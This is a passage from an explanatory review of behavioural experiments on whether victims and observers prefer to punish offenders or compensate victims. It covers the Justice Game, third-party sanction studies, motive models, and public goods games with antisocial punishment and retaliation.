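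Compensation and punishment both rose with the severity of the crime, but punishment rose faster. Among the 134 people who answered as victims, each standard deviation of severity added about 15 points of compensation and 20 points of punishment. Heffner and FeldmanHall conclude that people favour punishment for the gravest crimes and find compensation about as desirable for the milder ones. In their fitted model, however, the punishment rating was already 8 points higher at average severity, and the two lines meet only about one and a half standard deviations below the average.

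The ratings contradict the money games less directly than they might seem to. Participants could demand the maximum punishment and the maximum compensation, so they never had to choose between them. "A lot of punishment" and "a lot of compensation" also have no common unit, so an 8-point difference is hard to interpret. In the Justice Game, compensation removes B's whole loss because money replaces stolen money exactly. The preference for compensation may not extend to harms that money can only partly repair, such as an assault.

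### Whether observers are harsher than victims

The 2014 finding that observers punish where victims would settle for compensation has not held up well in later studies. In Heffner and FeldmanHall's first experiment, participants behaved much the same whether they decided as observers or as victims. Observers gained nothing from either option, and at full compensation the victim received 90 cents either way, so their choice depended only on what they wanted to happen to A. The procedure may have contributed to this similarity. The same people played both roles, which could have encouraged consistent answers, and they chose only between compensation and degrees of reversal, without the original game's other options.

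Son and colleagues found a milder difference. They gave 41 victims and 43 "jurors", all recruited at or near Brown University, repeated choices between compensate and reverse. They fitted a *drift diffusion model*, which treats a decision as evidence building up gradually until it reaches one of two boundaries. The model's starting point parameter measures which way a person leans before considering the case. On a scale where 0 is the boundary for compensating, 1 the boundary for reversing and 0.5 neutral, victims started between 0.42 and 0.44 at every level of unfairness. Jurors started at 0.45 for mildly unfair splits and at 0.48 for worse ones, which the researchers could not distinguish from neutral. Jurors also gave punishment more weight as the splits became more unfair, and victims did not. On this evidence, observers lack the victims' lean towards compensation and respond more to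 the size of the offence, but they do not start out leaning towards punishment.

Observers also respond to who the offender is. *Punishing the privileged* reports two experiments with 999 online participants, who could accept, compensate or reverse a split between two strangers. Participants first learned that one background colour meant high socioeconomic status (money, education and a respected job) and another meant low status. In the first experiment the colour appeared behind the victim's face, and in the second behind the offender's. The table shows the share of observers who reversed the split, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

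| What the observer knew | After a 60/40 split | After an 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| The victim had high status | 18% | 36% |
| The victim had low status | 23% | 45% |
| The offender had low status | 18% | 39% |
| The offender had high status | 31% | 56% |

A majority of observers punished, by reversing the split, only when a high-status offender made a very selfish offer. The share who reversed the split roughly tripled from the mildest condition to the most severe, although every observer had the same three free options. With three options, reversal could have been the most common choice even without a majority. Where 45% reversed the split, the other 55% either compensated or accepted.

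MDLinx's *This is your brain on injustice* describes a different experiment, also called the Justice Game, with the opposite result. Players could spend their own chips to respond after one player had taken chips from another. They were more likely to punish than to compensate, and they spent more on punishment as victims than as observers. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Responds to Injustice* reports that the anterior insula was involved when people decided to punish harm to themselves, and the amygdala when observers decided how severely to punish. This game differs from the original in what a response costs and in how the offender does harm, so it does not refute the 2014 result, but it makes it hard to believe that observers are generally harsher than victims.

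The victims' preference for free compensation is better supported, since it appears in both the online experiments and those at Brown. Observers' responses seem to depend on the size of the offence, who the offender is and perhaps the other options they see.

### What a response does to a reputation

Victims may also avoid punishing because others think less of them for it. In the fourth experiment by Heffner and FeldmanHall, 200 people played the Justice Game with all six options, as victims or as observers, and then picked partners for two more games. One was the trust game, in which a player hands money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it and the partner decides how much to return. The other was the dictator game, with the partner as the dictator. Participants knew only which option each candidate had chosen most often. They compared every type of candidate with every other type,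 so on average a type would be chosen in half of its comparisons.

For the trust game, participants chose victims in 80% of comparisons if the victims had compensated themselves, but in only 11% if they had rejected offers. The rate was similar, at 82%, for observers who had compensated victims. It was 73% for victims who had accepted unfair splits, but only 45% for observers who had accepted them on someone else's behalf. Accepting an unfair split may make a victim look forgiving but make an observer seem to condone the offence.

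Punishing damaged an observer's reputation less than a victim's. Participants picked observers who preferred Punish, reverse or reject more often than victims with the same preferences, by nearly one standard deviation. When participants wanted a generous partner for the dictator game, however, observers who had chosen Punish became less popular, while those who had chosen reverse or reject did not. The money that Punish destroys cannot explain the drop, because rejecting an offer destroys more.

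A review by FeldmanHall and colleagues cites earlier evidence that people trust those who punish, and that punishers do behave in a more trustworthy way. The partner-choice results are compatible with that evidence, but they suggest that punishers' appeal depends partly on whom they are compared with. A punisher who looks principled beside someone who ignored an offence can look vindictive beside someone who helped the victim. The names of the options may also have affected people's choices. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one showed participants those names, and few people would want a "Punisher" as a partner if a "Compensator" were available.

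The fifth experiment dropped compensation. Its 189 participants read about a case of shoplifting in which either the shop owner or a judge decided whether to fine the thief, and they rated that person's moral character on a scale from −50 to 50. The fitted ratings were about 32 for a judge who punished and 5 for one who did not, compared with −1 for an owner who punished and 29 for one who did not. Punishing therefore raised the judge's rating and lowered the owner's by similar amounts. However, a judge has a duty to punish that an ordinary bystander lacks, so part of the increase in the judge's rating may come from doing the job properly.

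These reputations give people a reason to compensate that Fehr and Schmidt's formula leaves out. Victims who expect to need partners in the future gain from sparing the offender, even if they would privately enjoy a reversal. The experiments show how people judge the responses, but they do not test whether victims choose compensation because they anticipate those judgements. Participants in the first two experiments were anonymous, so any influence of reputation on them must have come through habits formed elsewhere.

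### The missing offender

Son and colleagues, like Heffner and FeldmanHall, used preset offers and told participants that other people had made them. The experiments in *Punishing the privileged* did the same. In Son and colleagues' four money-game experiments, 17 of the 173 participants reported doubting that other people had made the offers, but their suspicion made no significant difference to their choices.

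Because the offers were preset, every participant responded to the same offences, which makes the comparisons cleaner but means the results concern only what victims and observers want. The participants' choices still allow a rough calculation of what a real A would have earned. In the rounds where B received 90 cents regardless, most victims left A with 90 as well, so greed would have earned A far more than the 50 cents from an even split. With the sliders, A would have ended up with close to those 50 cents, as under equity. In neither case would a learner rewarded only with money have had a clear reason to become fair.

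The games also divided only $1 or $10, and participants received a bonus from one randomly chosen round or from none. Heffner and FeldmanHall point to earlier work in which behaviour was the same at both stakes, but both sums are far smaller than a month's wages. Participants also paid nothing for whichever response they chose.

### How people learn to punish

The preference for compensation can change. In *Learning moral values* (FeldmanHall, Otto and Phelps, 2018), participants first responded to unfair splits as victims and mostly compensated themselves. They then made the same kind of decision for another person and received feedback on what that person would have wanted. After deciding for someone who preferred punishment, they also punished more on their own behalf. This change appeared both in the laboratory and online.

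A simple reinforcement-learning model, which stores a separate value for each response to each offer, described reasonably well how those participants learned. But a person might learn something more general. Someone who sees a victim reject a 90/10 split could infer that the victim hates unfairness and expect the same reaction to a 70/30 split that neither has seen yet.

*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* compares these two kinds of learning in the ultimatum game. In its first experiment, 200 participants responded to offers for themselves, then for a "Teacher" who gave feedback after each choice, and then for themselves again. Half had a Teacher who wanted to reject only offers that left the Teacher with too little, and half had one who also wanted to reject offers that left the Teacher with too much, such as 90 cents of a dollar. People rarely reject offers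 that favor them this way, because doing so costs them most of the money.

When they returned to their own games, participants in the second group were more willing than before to reject offers that favoured them. Their rejection rate changed by about 10 percentage points more than the first group's when the offer gave them 70 cents, and by about 15 points more when it gave them 90. So they had learned to sacrifice up to 90 cents for the sake of equality. The best-fitting model estimated how strongly the Teacher disliked being behind and being ahead, and updated those estimates after each piece of feedback, rather than storing a separate value for each offer. The two estimated quantities correspond to α and β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

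The journal eLife's assessment, however, rates the evidence as incomplete, mainly because the two groups might have diverged for another reason. Guilt about receiving too much may fade over many rounds, and fade faster in people who observe a selfish Teacher. The ultimatum game also gives players no way to compensate anyone, so the experiment shows that people acquire a willingness to reject offers, but it doesn't show whether they would acquire a preference for compensating equally well.

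Groups can shift people's choices without giving any feedback. In the first experiment by Son and colleagues, 41 participants each shared the role of victim with four others and voted last, after seeing the other four votes. The majority's choice decided the outcome. Participants were more likely to reverse the split when more of the others had voted to do so, and the group's votes shifted the predicted rate of punishment by up to 30 percentage points. In the later version with only two options, the shift reached 40 points for victims and nearly 30 for jurors.

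Much of that could be momentary conformity. When four people have already agreed, the fifth vote changes nothing, and according to the drift diffusion model, participants needed less evidence to decide when they faced a clear majority. But in the same model, each additional punisher also made punishment seem more worthwhile. A second experiment, with 48 participants, provides better evidence that some of the influence lasts. Participants voted first, so they knew only what earlier groups had done, and they met new partners in every round. They still followed the most recent group that had faced an equally unfair split, although much more weakly.

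In another experiment, Son and colleagues asked 226 people to judge assaults and thefts, and other people's opinions again influenced their ratings. Jurors conformed more than victims, the reverse of the pattern in the money games. The researchers suggest that the hypothetical setting or the seriousness of the crimes might explain the difference.

A shift of 40 percentage points in how often victims choose reverse could change whether A earns more from an unfair split than a fair one. Reversal deters a 9/1 split only if victims choose it more than half the time. If victims reverse one such split in five and otherwise choose compensate, A averages $7.40. If seeing others punish raises that rate to three in five, A averages $4.20, less than the $5 from dividing fairly. Both rates are invented for the example, but a 40-point shift is the largest that Son and colleagues observed.

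## What observers pay for when the list of options changes

Players in the Justice Game chose among sanctions that cost them nothing. Observers who have to pay often do nothing, and those who act usually help the victim. *An exploration of third parties' preference for compensation over punishment*, by Janne van Doorn, Marcel Zeelenberg and Seger Breugelmans, provides the most systematic evidence, from six experiments with 1,355 participants.

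The basic version uses the 80/20 split between Mark and Rick from the opening section. The observer can keep the $50 or use it to compensate Rick or punish Mark, but not both. Each dollar spent adds $3 for Rick or takes $3 from Mark, except in one condition of the fourth experiment.

| Experiment and condition | Compensated | Punished | Kept the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Mark plays one game | 31.4% | 7.2% | 61.4% |
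| 1: Mark plays several games | 37.4% | 5.8% | 56.8% |
| 2: one game (students) | 56.7% | 7.5% | 35.8% |
| 2: 20 games (students) | 52.9% | 14.3% | 32.8% |
| 3: Mark is unfair every time | 39.0% | 20.0% | 41.0% |
| 3: Mark is fair every time | 22.8% | 2.0% | 75.2% |
| 4: both responses move $3 per dollar | 41.6% | 7.9% | 50.5% |
| 4: compensation moves only $1 per dollar | 27.7% | 10.9% | 61.4% |
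| 5: no option to compensate | – | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| 5: all three options | 37.3% | 3.9% | 58.8% |
| 6: the participant is the only observer | 38.8% | 8.2% | 53.1% |
| 6: two observers, the participant decides | 34.6% | 9.6% | 55.8% |
| 6: two observers, the other one decides | 39.6% | 10.9% | 49.5% |

In every condition where participants could either compensate or punish, more of them compensated. But in nine of the eleven conditions that van Doorn and colleagues ran online, more than half kept the money. Only about a third of the students kept it.

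The scenarios were hypothetical, so the $50 was not real money. Van Doorn and colleagues argue that real costs would make punishment even rarer. They may be right, but real costs should also discourage compensation, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how often people would do either with their own money.

The preference for compensation fits earlier work. In *Punitive versus compensatory reactions to injustice* (Lotz, Okimoto and colleagues, 2011) and *Third-party sanctioning and compensation behavior* (Chavez and Bicchieri, 2013), observers could also pay either to compensate or to punish, and van Doorn and colleagues cite both as finding more compensation. In an older experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 74% of participants gave up $1 so that a person who had shared fairly would get $5 and a person who had shared unfairly would get nothing. This choice both rewarded the fair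 person and punished the unfair one, so the experiment could not show which mattered more to participants.

### Repeated unfairness and the missing baseline

If observers punish to change an offender's later behaviour, they should punish more when the offender will play again. In the first two experiments, telling participants that Mark would play again made no detectable difference. In the third, Mark had already kept $80 or $90 at the expense of three other players when he gave a fourth, Daniel, $20. The punishment rate reached 20.0%, the highest in the series, but was about half the rate of compensation.

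On average, the people who did respond in that condition spent well over the $20 that would have closed the gap. Punishers spent $34.32, enough to remove $103, though Mark had only $80 from that game. Compensators spent $28.87, which would leave Daniel with about $107.

Only the third of the six experiments shows what people do when nobody has been unfair. Even when Mark gave everyone half, 22.8% of participants compensated a player who had lost nothing. Compensation was more common than punishment by 19 percentage points after unfair treatment and by 21 points after fair treatment. Mark's unfairness increased compensation by about 16 points and punishment by about 18. Much of the apparent preference for compensation may therefore be a general preference for giving money over destroying it, rather than a belief about how to respond to injustice. The distinction would not change the benefit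 to Daniel, who gets the money whatever the motive.

Observers could also have selfish reasons to prefer compensating victims over punishing offenders. *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, which covers 24 studies with 21,296 participants, reports that people think better of observers who compensate than of those who punish. Even participants who preferred to punish wanted partners who compensate. Van Doorn and colleagues add that a punished offender might retaliate and a compensated victim might return the favour.

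### Taking compensation off the list

In their fifth experiment, van Doorn and colleagues let 102 people choose between compensating, punishing Mark, and keeping the money, and gave another 102 only the last two options. Sixteen people punished Mark when they could not compensate, compared with 4 when they could. The published statistical test exaggerates this contrast because it compares all three choices at once, even though nobody in one group could compensate. In a test of the punishment rates alone, calculated from the published percentages, a difference this large would still arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

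When compensation was an option, 38 people chose it. In that group, 12 fewer people punished and 26 fewer kept their money than in the group without the option. The two groups contained different people, so these are net changes, not counts of individuals who switched. They suggest that about a third of the compensators would otherwise have punished and the rest would have kept their money.

The option to compensate therefore helps Rick more than it helps Mark. Based on the average amounts participants said they would spend, Mark can expect about $74 when observers can only punish and about $78 when they can also compensate, while Rick's expected money rises from $20 to about $37. Mark would have earned $50 from an even split, so if he only wants to maximise his money, a single observer gives him no reason to be fair in either case. If several observers acted independently and each punisher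 spent the average amount, it would take about five observers to make the 80/20 split unprofitable when they can only punish, and about nineteen when they can also compensate.

Rodrigues, Nagowski and colleagues (2018), in *Altruistic punishment is connected to trait anger, not trait altruism*, varied the options given to the same people. Their 57 participants watched supposed dictators divide eight cents. Participants could only punish in the first block of rounds, only compensate in the second, and do both in the third. Each cent they spent changed the dictator's or the recipient's payoff by one cent. On each response, they could spend up to the amount the dictator had kept.

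| Share of the available money spent on | Dictator gave nothing | Dictator gave 2 cents | Dictator gave half | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing, when it was the only option | 49% | 39% | 19% | 36% |
| Compensating, when it was the only option | 41% | 33% | 13% | 29% |
| Punishing, when both were available | 38% | 29% | 18% | 28% |
| Compensating, when both were available | 46% | 41% | 29% | 39% |

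Participants spent more on punishing than on compensating when only one option was available, but more on compensating when both were. In the third block, where both were available, they had a separate budget for each, so running out of money does not explain why they cut back on punishment. But everyone played the blocks in the same order, and participants may have tired of punishing by the end. The extra spending on compensation in the third block was again no larger after the greediest split (8 points) than after an equal one (11 points).

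Rodrigues and colleagues also found that when participants could both compensate and punish, those who scored higher on altruism compensated more. There was weaker evidence that those prone to anger punished more. When participants had only one option, altruism predicted neither response. Hu, Strang and Weber (2015), in *Helping or punishing strangers*, cite a similar result by Leliveld and colleagues, in which observers with little empathic concern preferred to punish and those with more of it preferred to help. Rodrigues and colleagues found no such link with empathic concern, though their scale for it was unreliable.

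### A taking game with the opposite result

In *Neurobiological Mechanisms of Responding to Injustice*, Stallen, Rossi and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 54 men as they played the taking game that MDLinx reported on. Two players started each round with 200 chips each, and one of them, the Taker, could take up to 100 from the other. An observer with 200 chips could then spend up to 100, and each chip spent moved three. Participants were paid real money for six randomly chosen rounds, although a computer had set the Takers' choices.

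Observers spent an average of 23.5 chips on punishment and 13.9 on compensation. When participants were the victims, they spent an average of 38.1 on punishment. The ventral striatum, a brain region involved in processing rewards, was more active when participants punished than when they compensated. Stallen and colleagues suggest that punishing felt more rewarding, but they warn against inferring feelings from brain activity. Their comparison also combined punishment by observers and victims, so some of the difference may reflect the satisfaction of revenge.

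Stallen and colleagues suggest that this result differs from van Doorn's because the offences differed. In van Doorn's study, Mark divided money that belonged to neither player, whereas in theirs the Taker took chips that the victim already had, which earlier work suggests people consider a worse violation. The price of responding cannot explain the difference, because each dollar or chip spent changed another player's total by three in both studies. Who made the decision cannot explain it either, because both studies include unaffected observers, and van Doorn's sixth experiment found no difference when somebody else would carry out the decision.

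Observers in the taking game also had different options, since each round let them either punish or compensate but never choose between the two. In the first two blocks by Rodrigues and colleagues, which also offered one response at a time, observers punished more than they compensated, even though the dictators only divided money. Other differences may have contributed. Stallen and colleagues used real payments and only men, and they told participants to punish a Taker even if they expected another player to do so. No experiment has varied these features one by one.

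Averages like Stallen's also combine how often people act with how much they spend. Galak and Chow found that many people compensate a little, while the few who punish do so heavily. In their first experiment, observers saw a player either keep all the money for five rounds or share it equally. A random event then gave the selfish player an extra $25 or took $25 from the fair one, and observers could pay to correct it. Galak and Chow argue that a small gift satisfies people's sense of duty to someone who has suffered a loss, whereas a small penalty seems pointless because it would not deter anyone. Because the gain or loss was due to chance, the person observers compensated was not a victim of the selfish player.

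This pattern does not reconcile the two studies either. In van Doorn's first experiment, punishers spent more on average than compensators ($27.20 versus $18.26 in the single game), but there were so few punishers that observers still spent about three times as much on compensation overall.

### Whether the method produces the punishment

Some psychologists doubt that unaffected observers want to punish at all. Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, identify five features of the usual third-party punishment game that could inflate punishment:

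- Observers can only punish or refrain, so every careless answer counts as punishment.
- The other players see the result, and an observer may punish to impress them.
- Observers often respond in advance to a whole series of possible splits, which hints that their answers ought to vary.
- Responding in advance also requires them to predict how angry they will feel, and people predict such feelings badly.
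- Questionnaires about anger may pick up envy of the dictator's money.

They designed a game without these features. A computer posing as another player took either $4 or nothing from someone who had $5. The participant was either the victim or a witness who also had $5. In a second round, everyone started with $5 again and nobody was watching. The participant could give money to the offender, do nothing, or remove money from the offender by paying a quarter of the amount removed. Removing $4 would cancel the offender's gain. Of the 61 victims, 13 removed at least that much, but only 2 of the 65 witnesses did. Witnesses of unfairness were more envious than witnesses of fair treatment, but no angrier.

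The game removed the artefacts, but it also removed one reason to punish, which is to close a gap in money. The offender and the witness each began the second round with $5, so taking money from the offender created a gap in that round. The witness also had no way to help the victim, so the experiment cannot show whether witnesses were indifferent to the offence or would have preferred to compensate the victim.

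When Pedersen and colleagues described the same game to people online and asked what they would do, 16% of witnesses said they would remove at least $4, compared with 3% who did so in the real game. Van Doorn's hypothetical observers, most of whom also answered online, may likewise have overstated what they would do. But among students at the university where the real game took place, the hypothetical figure was 6%, so the larger gap online may have more to do with who answered than with the difference between imagining and acting.

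Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2016), in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment*, tested two of the suspected causes by varying how much money observers had and whether they responded in advance. Observers with less money reported more envy, but neither change significantly affected punishment. This weakens the explanations based on envy and answering in advance, but the limited list of options and the audience remain possible causes. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) likewise accept that observers in the laboratory often spend real money to punish anonymously. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Humans might not be altruistic avengers after all, study finds* (2018) describes a later series of experiments that again found little inclination to punish selflessly on behalf of strangers.

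The figures from Rodrigues and colleagues support the complaint about the list of options. When participants could only punish, they spent 19% of the available money on punishing dictators who had shared equally. But participants also "compensated" people who had been treated fairly, and they spent more on this in the block that offered both options. To measure how people respond to unfairness, an experimenter has to subtract what they spend on the same response when there was no unfairness, whether that response is punishment or compensation.

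### A model with seven motives

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the motives behind both helping and punishing in *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors*. Their 157 laboratory participants each made 300 decisions. In every round, an observer with 50 tokens saw a split of about 100 tokens and received one offer, which they could only accept or refuse. The offer was either to punish the offender or to help the victim, at a stated cost. Participants accepted 25% of the offers to help and 18% of the offers to punish.

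Suppose the split is 90/10 and the offer costs 20 tokens, each of which moves three.

| | Do nothing | Punish | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Offender | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Victim | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Gap between offender and victim | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Offender's and victim's total | 100 | 40 | 160 |

Both responses narrow the gap by the same amount, so an observer who cares only about that gap has no reason to prefer either. As in the Justice Game, a dislike of being behind favours punishing, so it cannot explain why people prefer to help. The last row suggests that they may prefer helping because they care about how much the other two have in total, a motive Wu and colleagues call *efficiency concern*.

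Their model combines self-interest with seven motives. People in the model dislike being behind and being ahead, as Fehr and Schmidt proposed, and they also dislike the gap between offender and victim. They care about efficiency and about whether the victim ends up ahead of the offender, a reversal that participants tended to favour. The last two motives make people act as if the gap matters less when intervening is expensive. One helps them excuse doing nothing, and the other lets them feel that a costly intervention has solved more of the problem than it has.

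Wu and colleagues added the motives in stages, and each addition improved the fit even after a penalty for complexity. The participants fell into three groups. "Justice warriors" (35%) intervened often, especially against large gaps. "Pragmatic helpers" (18%) preferred helping and paid little attention to the cost or the size of the gap. "Rational moralists" (47%) rarely intervened unless it was cheap. The same groups appeared in an online experiment with 1,258 participants, but another 39% responded to a single feature of the offers or apparently at random.

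The model can also reproduce the punishment in the taking game by Stallen and colleagues, but only if efficiency concern is set to zero. Wu and colleagues justify this by suggesting that people stop caring about the total payoff when the offender has robbed someone. The explanation is plausible, but they chose the assumption to match a result they already knew. Measuring efficiency concern separately in a taking game and a dividing game would test the explanation.

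The observers in this experiment were never offered punishment and help together, so the model has not been tested with both options available. Fixed motives could produce the shift in van Doorn's fifth experiment. Someone who prefers compensating to punishing, and punishing to doing nothing, will punish until compensation becomes available and then compensate. The earlier calculation for victim B also showed a choice changing without any change in preferences.

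### Adding an option, changing its price, changing its effect

Making compensation less effective has a similar result to removing it. In van Doorn's fourth experiment, each dollar spent on compensation gave Rick the usual $3 in one group but only $1 in the other. At the lower rate, closing the $60 gap by compensation would cost more than the observer's whole $50. In the lower-rate group, 14 fewer people compensated, 3 more punished and 11 more kept their money than in the usual-rate group. The drop in compensation was statistically significant when tested alone, but the overall difference among the three choices was not.

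In that experiment and the fifth one, most of the people who would have compensated seem to have kept their money when compensation became weak or unavailable. About 3 in 14 turned to punishment when compensation was weak, and 12 in 38 did when it was unavailable. The first fraction rests on only three people, so the underlying rates may not differ.

In the fourth experiment, Van Doorn and colleagues weakened compensation and left punishment unchanged, though they describe the experiment as giving punishment the greater impact. Raising Rick's money by a given amount now cost observers three times as much. Those who still compensated spent more, $26.78 instead of $17.94, but Rick received only half as much.

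Wu and colleagues varied cost and effectiveness separately. Their participants accepted fewer offers as the cost rose from 10 to 50 tokens, even though a more expensive offer moved more money at the same rate. They accepted more offers when each token moved three instead of one and a half, and the higher rate increased their preference for helping over punishing. An observer who cares about the total would show the same shift toward helping, since a more powerful punishment destroys more money. But each offer stood alone, so a participant who found helping too expensive could not choose to punish instead and could only refuse.

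The effect of adding compensation to the list of options is therefore better documented than the effect of changing the options' prices. None of these experiments made punishment cheaper while keeping compensation at its usual price, so they cannot show how cheap punishment would have to be before most observers who act would choose it.

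## What sanctions do to later behaviour in human groups

Most of the experiments described so far recorded the choices of victims and observers, but had no real offender whose behaviour could change. To study how sanctions affect later behaviour, economists often use the *public goods game*, in which group members decide each round how much to contribute to a shared project. The game is a *social dilemma*, meaning that each member gains by acting selfishly but all of them lose if everyone does.

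In the version used in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), four players each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to keep and how many to contribute to the project. Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every member, or 1.6 in total, so the contributor loses 0.6 and each of the others gains 0.4. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes.

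Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth, the *free rider*, contributes nothing. The project pays each player 24 tokens, and the free rider also keeps the original 20, ending with 44. The free rider is the offender and the contributors are the victims. An unfair split of $10 only moves money between players, but free-riding also reduces the total. Compared with everyone contributing, the offender gains 12 tokens and the victims lose 8 each, or 24 together.

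In the version with punishment, players then see what the others contributed and can assign each of them up to ten points. Each point costs the punisher one token and the target three, and nobody receives those tokens. The table compares this sanction with other possible responses, using figures calculated from the rules of the game. *q* is again the probability that the response follows.

| Response to one free rider | Free rider ends with | Each contributor ends with | Group total | Free-riding stops paying when |
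|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 24 | 116 | never |
| An outsider makes up the victims' losses | 44 | 32 | 140 | never |
| Each victim assigns two points | 26 | 22 | 92 | *q* > 0.67 |
| All four share their income equally | 29 | 29 | 116 | *q* > 0.80 |
| The free rider makes up the victims' losses | 20 | 32 | 116 | *q* > 0.50 |

Equal sharing could not deter the offender in the $10 game, but it can here because free-riding leaves less to share. Who pays the victims matters even more. Contributors end with 32 whether an outsider or the free rider compensates them, but the free rider has a reason to contribute only if they would otherwise have to pay.

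Punishment leaves each victim with 22 tokens, two fewer than if they had done nothing. They recover those two tokens only if the free rider contributes more later. If they are still in the same group and the free rider contributes everything in the next round, each victim gets 8 more tokens, which more than makes up the loss.

### Contributions rise at once, earnings later

People contribute more when others can punish them. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, a working paper that became a much-cited article in 2000, had 112 students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some played the punishment rounds first and others second. Forty students stayed in the same groups of four, and 72 joined a new group every round. The payoffs from the project were those described above, but each punishment point took a tenth of the target's income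 for the round, and extra points became more expensive. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Among students in stable groups, 82.5% contributed everything in the last round with punishment, and 53% contributed nothing in the last round without it.

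Students punished for contributing less than their full 20 tokens usually gave more in the next round. In stable groups, this happened after 89% of the 125 sanctions, with an average increase of 4.6 tokens. In changing groups, it was 78% of 368 sanctions, with an average increase of 3.8. These figures probably overstate the effect of punishment, because someone who has just given unusually little may give more next time anyway. It would be better to compare the punished students with players who gave equally little but were not punished.

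The threat of punishment also raised contributions before anyone had carried it out. When the punishment rounds came second, contributions jumped in the first of them. Fehr and Gächter point out that this jump is hard to explain with models in which purely selfish players learn from past rewards. The simple learner A from the opening section could not have made it, because A lowers its estimate for greed only after greed has reduced its reward. People, however, can anticipate a sanction. In a questionnaire, 33 other people imagined a group in which three members had given between 14 and 18 francs and one had given 2. Their median rating of their own anger at the free rider was 6 out of 7. When they imagined being the free rider, they expected the others' anger to reach 7.

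The improvement depended on the threat of punishment, and ten rounds with punishment did not give these students a lasting habit of contributing. When the rounds without punishment came second, contributions fell immediately, and in the changing groups they fell below 2 tokens by the eighth such round.

Earnings rose later than contributions. In the first round, groups that could punish earned roughly 40% less than groups that could not, because they spent heavily on sanctions while contributions were still moderate. Stable groups with punishment moved ahead of those without it in the fourth round and were about 20% ahead by the tenth. Changing groups with punishment needed nine rounds to move ahead and finished about 10% ahead. If the experiment had ended after three rounds, the results would have suggested that punishment lowered earnings in both kinds of group.

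Players in the changing groups punished even though they would probably never meet the offender again, so self-interest does not explain their punishment. Fehr and Gächter also ran two sessions in which no two people met more than once, and players punished in much the same way, even in the final round. Their later *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002) presents such punishment as part of the answer to the evolutionary puzzle of why people cooperate with strangers when they have little reputation to gain.

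### When contributors are the ones punished

Herrmann and colleagues took their design from that later paper and ran it with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds. The chance to punish raised contributions in 11 of the cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them. It made no significant difference in the other five. The table shows eight of the cities.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
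|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Average contributions varied much more across the cities with punishment, from 5.7 to 18 tokens, than without it, from 4.9 to 11.5. Without punishment, the averages in Copenhagen and Dnipropetrovsk were within a token of each other. When students could punish, those in Copenhagen came close to full cooperation, while contributions in Dnipropetrovsk barely changed.

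The cities differed mainly in whom students punished. Students everywhere punished free riders, and the amounts varied only modestly between cities. But in some cities they also punished people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more, sometimes as harshly as they punished free riders. Herrmann and colleagues call this *antisocial punishment*. Cities with more of it had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities.

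The payoffs help explain why punishing contributors does so much damage. A selfish player loses 12 tokens by contributing all 20, and each punishment point takes 3 tokens from its target, so punishment makes contributing worthwhile only if a free rider can expect over four points more than a full contributor. In Boston, students spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing each person who had given at least 11 tokens less than they had. Three full contributors punishing at that rate would take about 25 tokens from a free rider, twice what free-riding gained. If they punished a full contributor just as heavily, the free rider would again be 12 tokens better off, however severe the punishment.

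Sanctions also leave the group worse off unless they raise contributions enough to make up for the tokens they destroy. Each punishment point destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, while each extra token contributed to the project creates only 0.6. A point must therefore bring in almost 7 extra tokens of contributions, over however many rounds, before the group gains. In Boston, contributions rose from 9.3 to 18 tokens, which added about 5.2 tokens per person per round, enough to offset 1.3 points each. In Muscat, Riyadh and Athens, contributions did not rise, so every point was a loss to the group.

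Revenge probably accounts for some of the antisocial punishment. Across the cities as a whole, people who had been punished more in one round punished contributors more in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest two other motives, a desire for dominance and resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad.

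Some of this punishment may have been better intended than its name implies. The measure includes punishing someone who gave the same amount, and a player who gives 5 tokens might punish another who gave 5 in the hope that both will give more. In most cities, players punished larger contributors less, as one would expect if some punishers were trying to raise contributions.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. Herrmann and colleagues infer that informal sanctions work best alongside good formal institutions and do not replace them. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation among 16 groups of students, and countries with weak courts differ from others in many other ways. Students in the cities that later spent most on antisocial punishment had also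 contributed least in the first punishment round, before anyone had been punished. So the students seem to have arrived with different expectations, and antisocial punishment may be partly a symptom of low cooperation as well as a cause.

### Retaliation

In those experiments, punished players could only guess who had punished them. Nikiforakis added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's game in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004). Players learned how many punishment points each of the others had given them, and those who had been punished could then punish back. In the groups that changed every round, players used 136 of their 1,080 opportunities to punish, and the targets retaliated against a quarter of those sanctions. Just over half of the retaliators returned exactly as many points as they had received.

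| Average contribution in changing groups, out of 20 | No punishment | Punishment and retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
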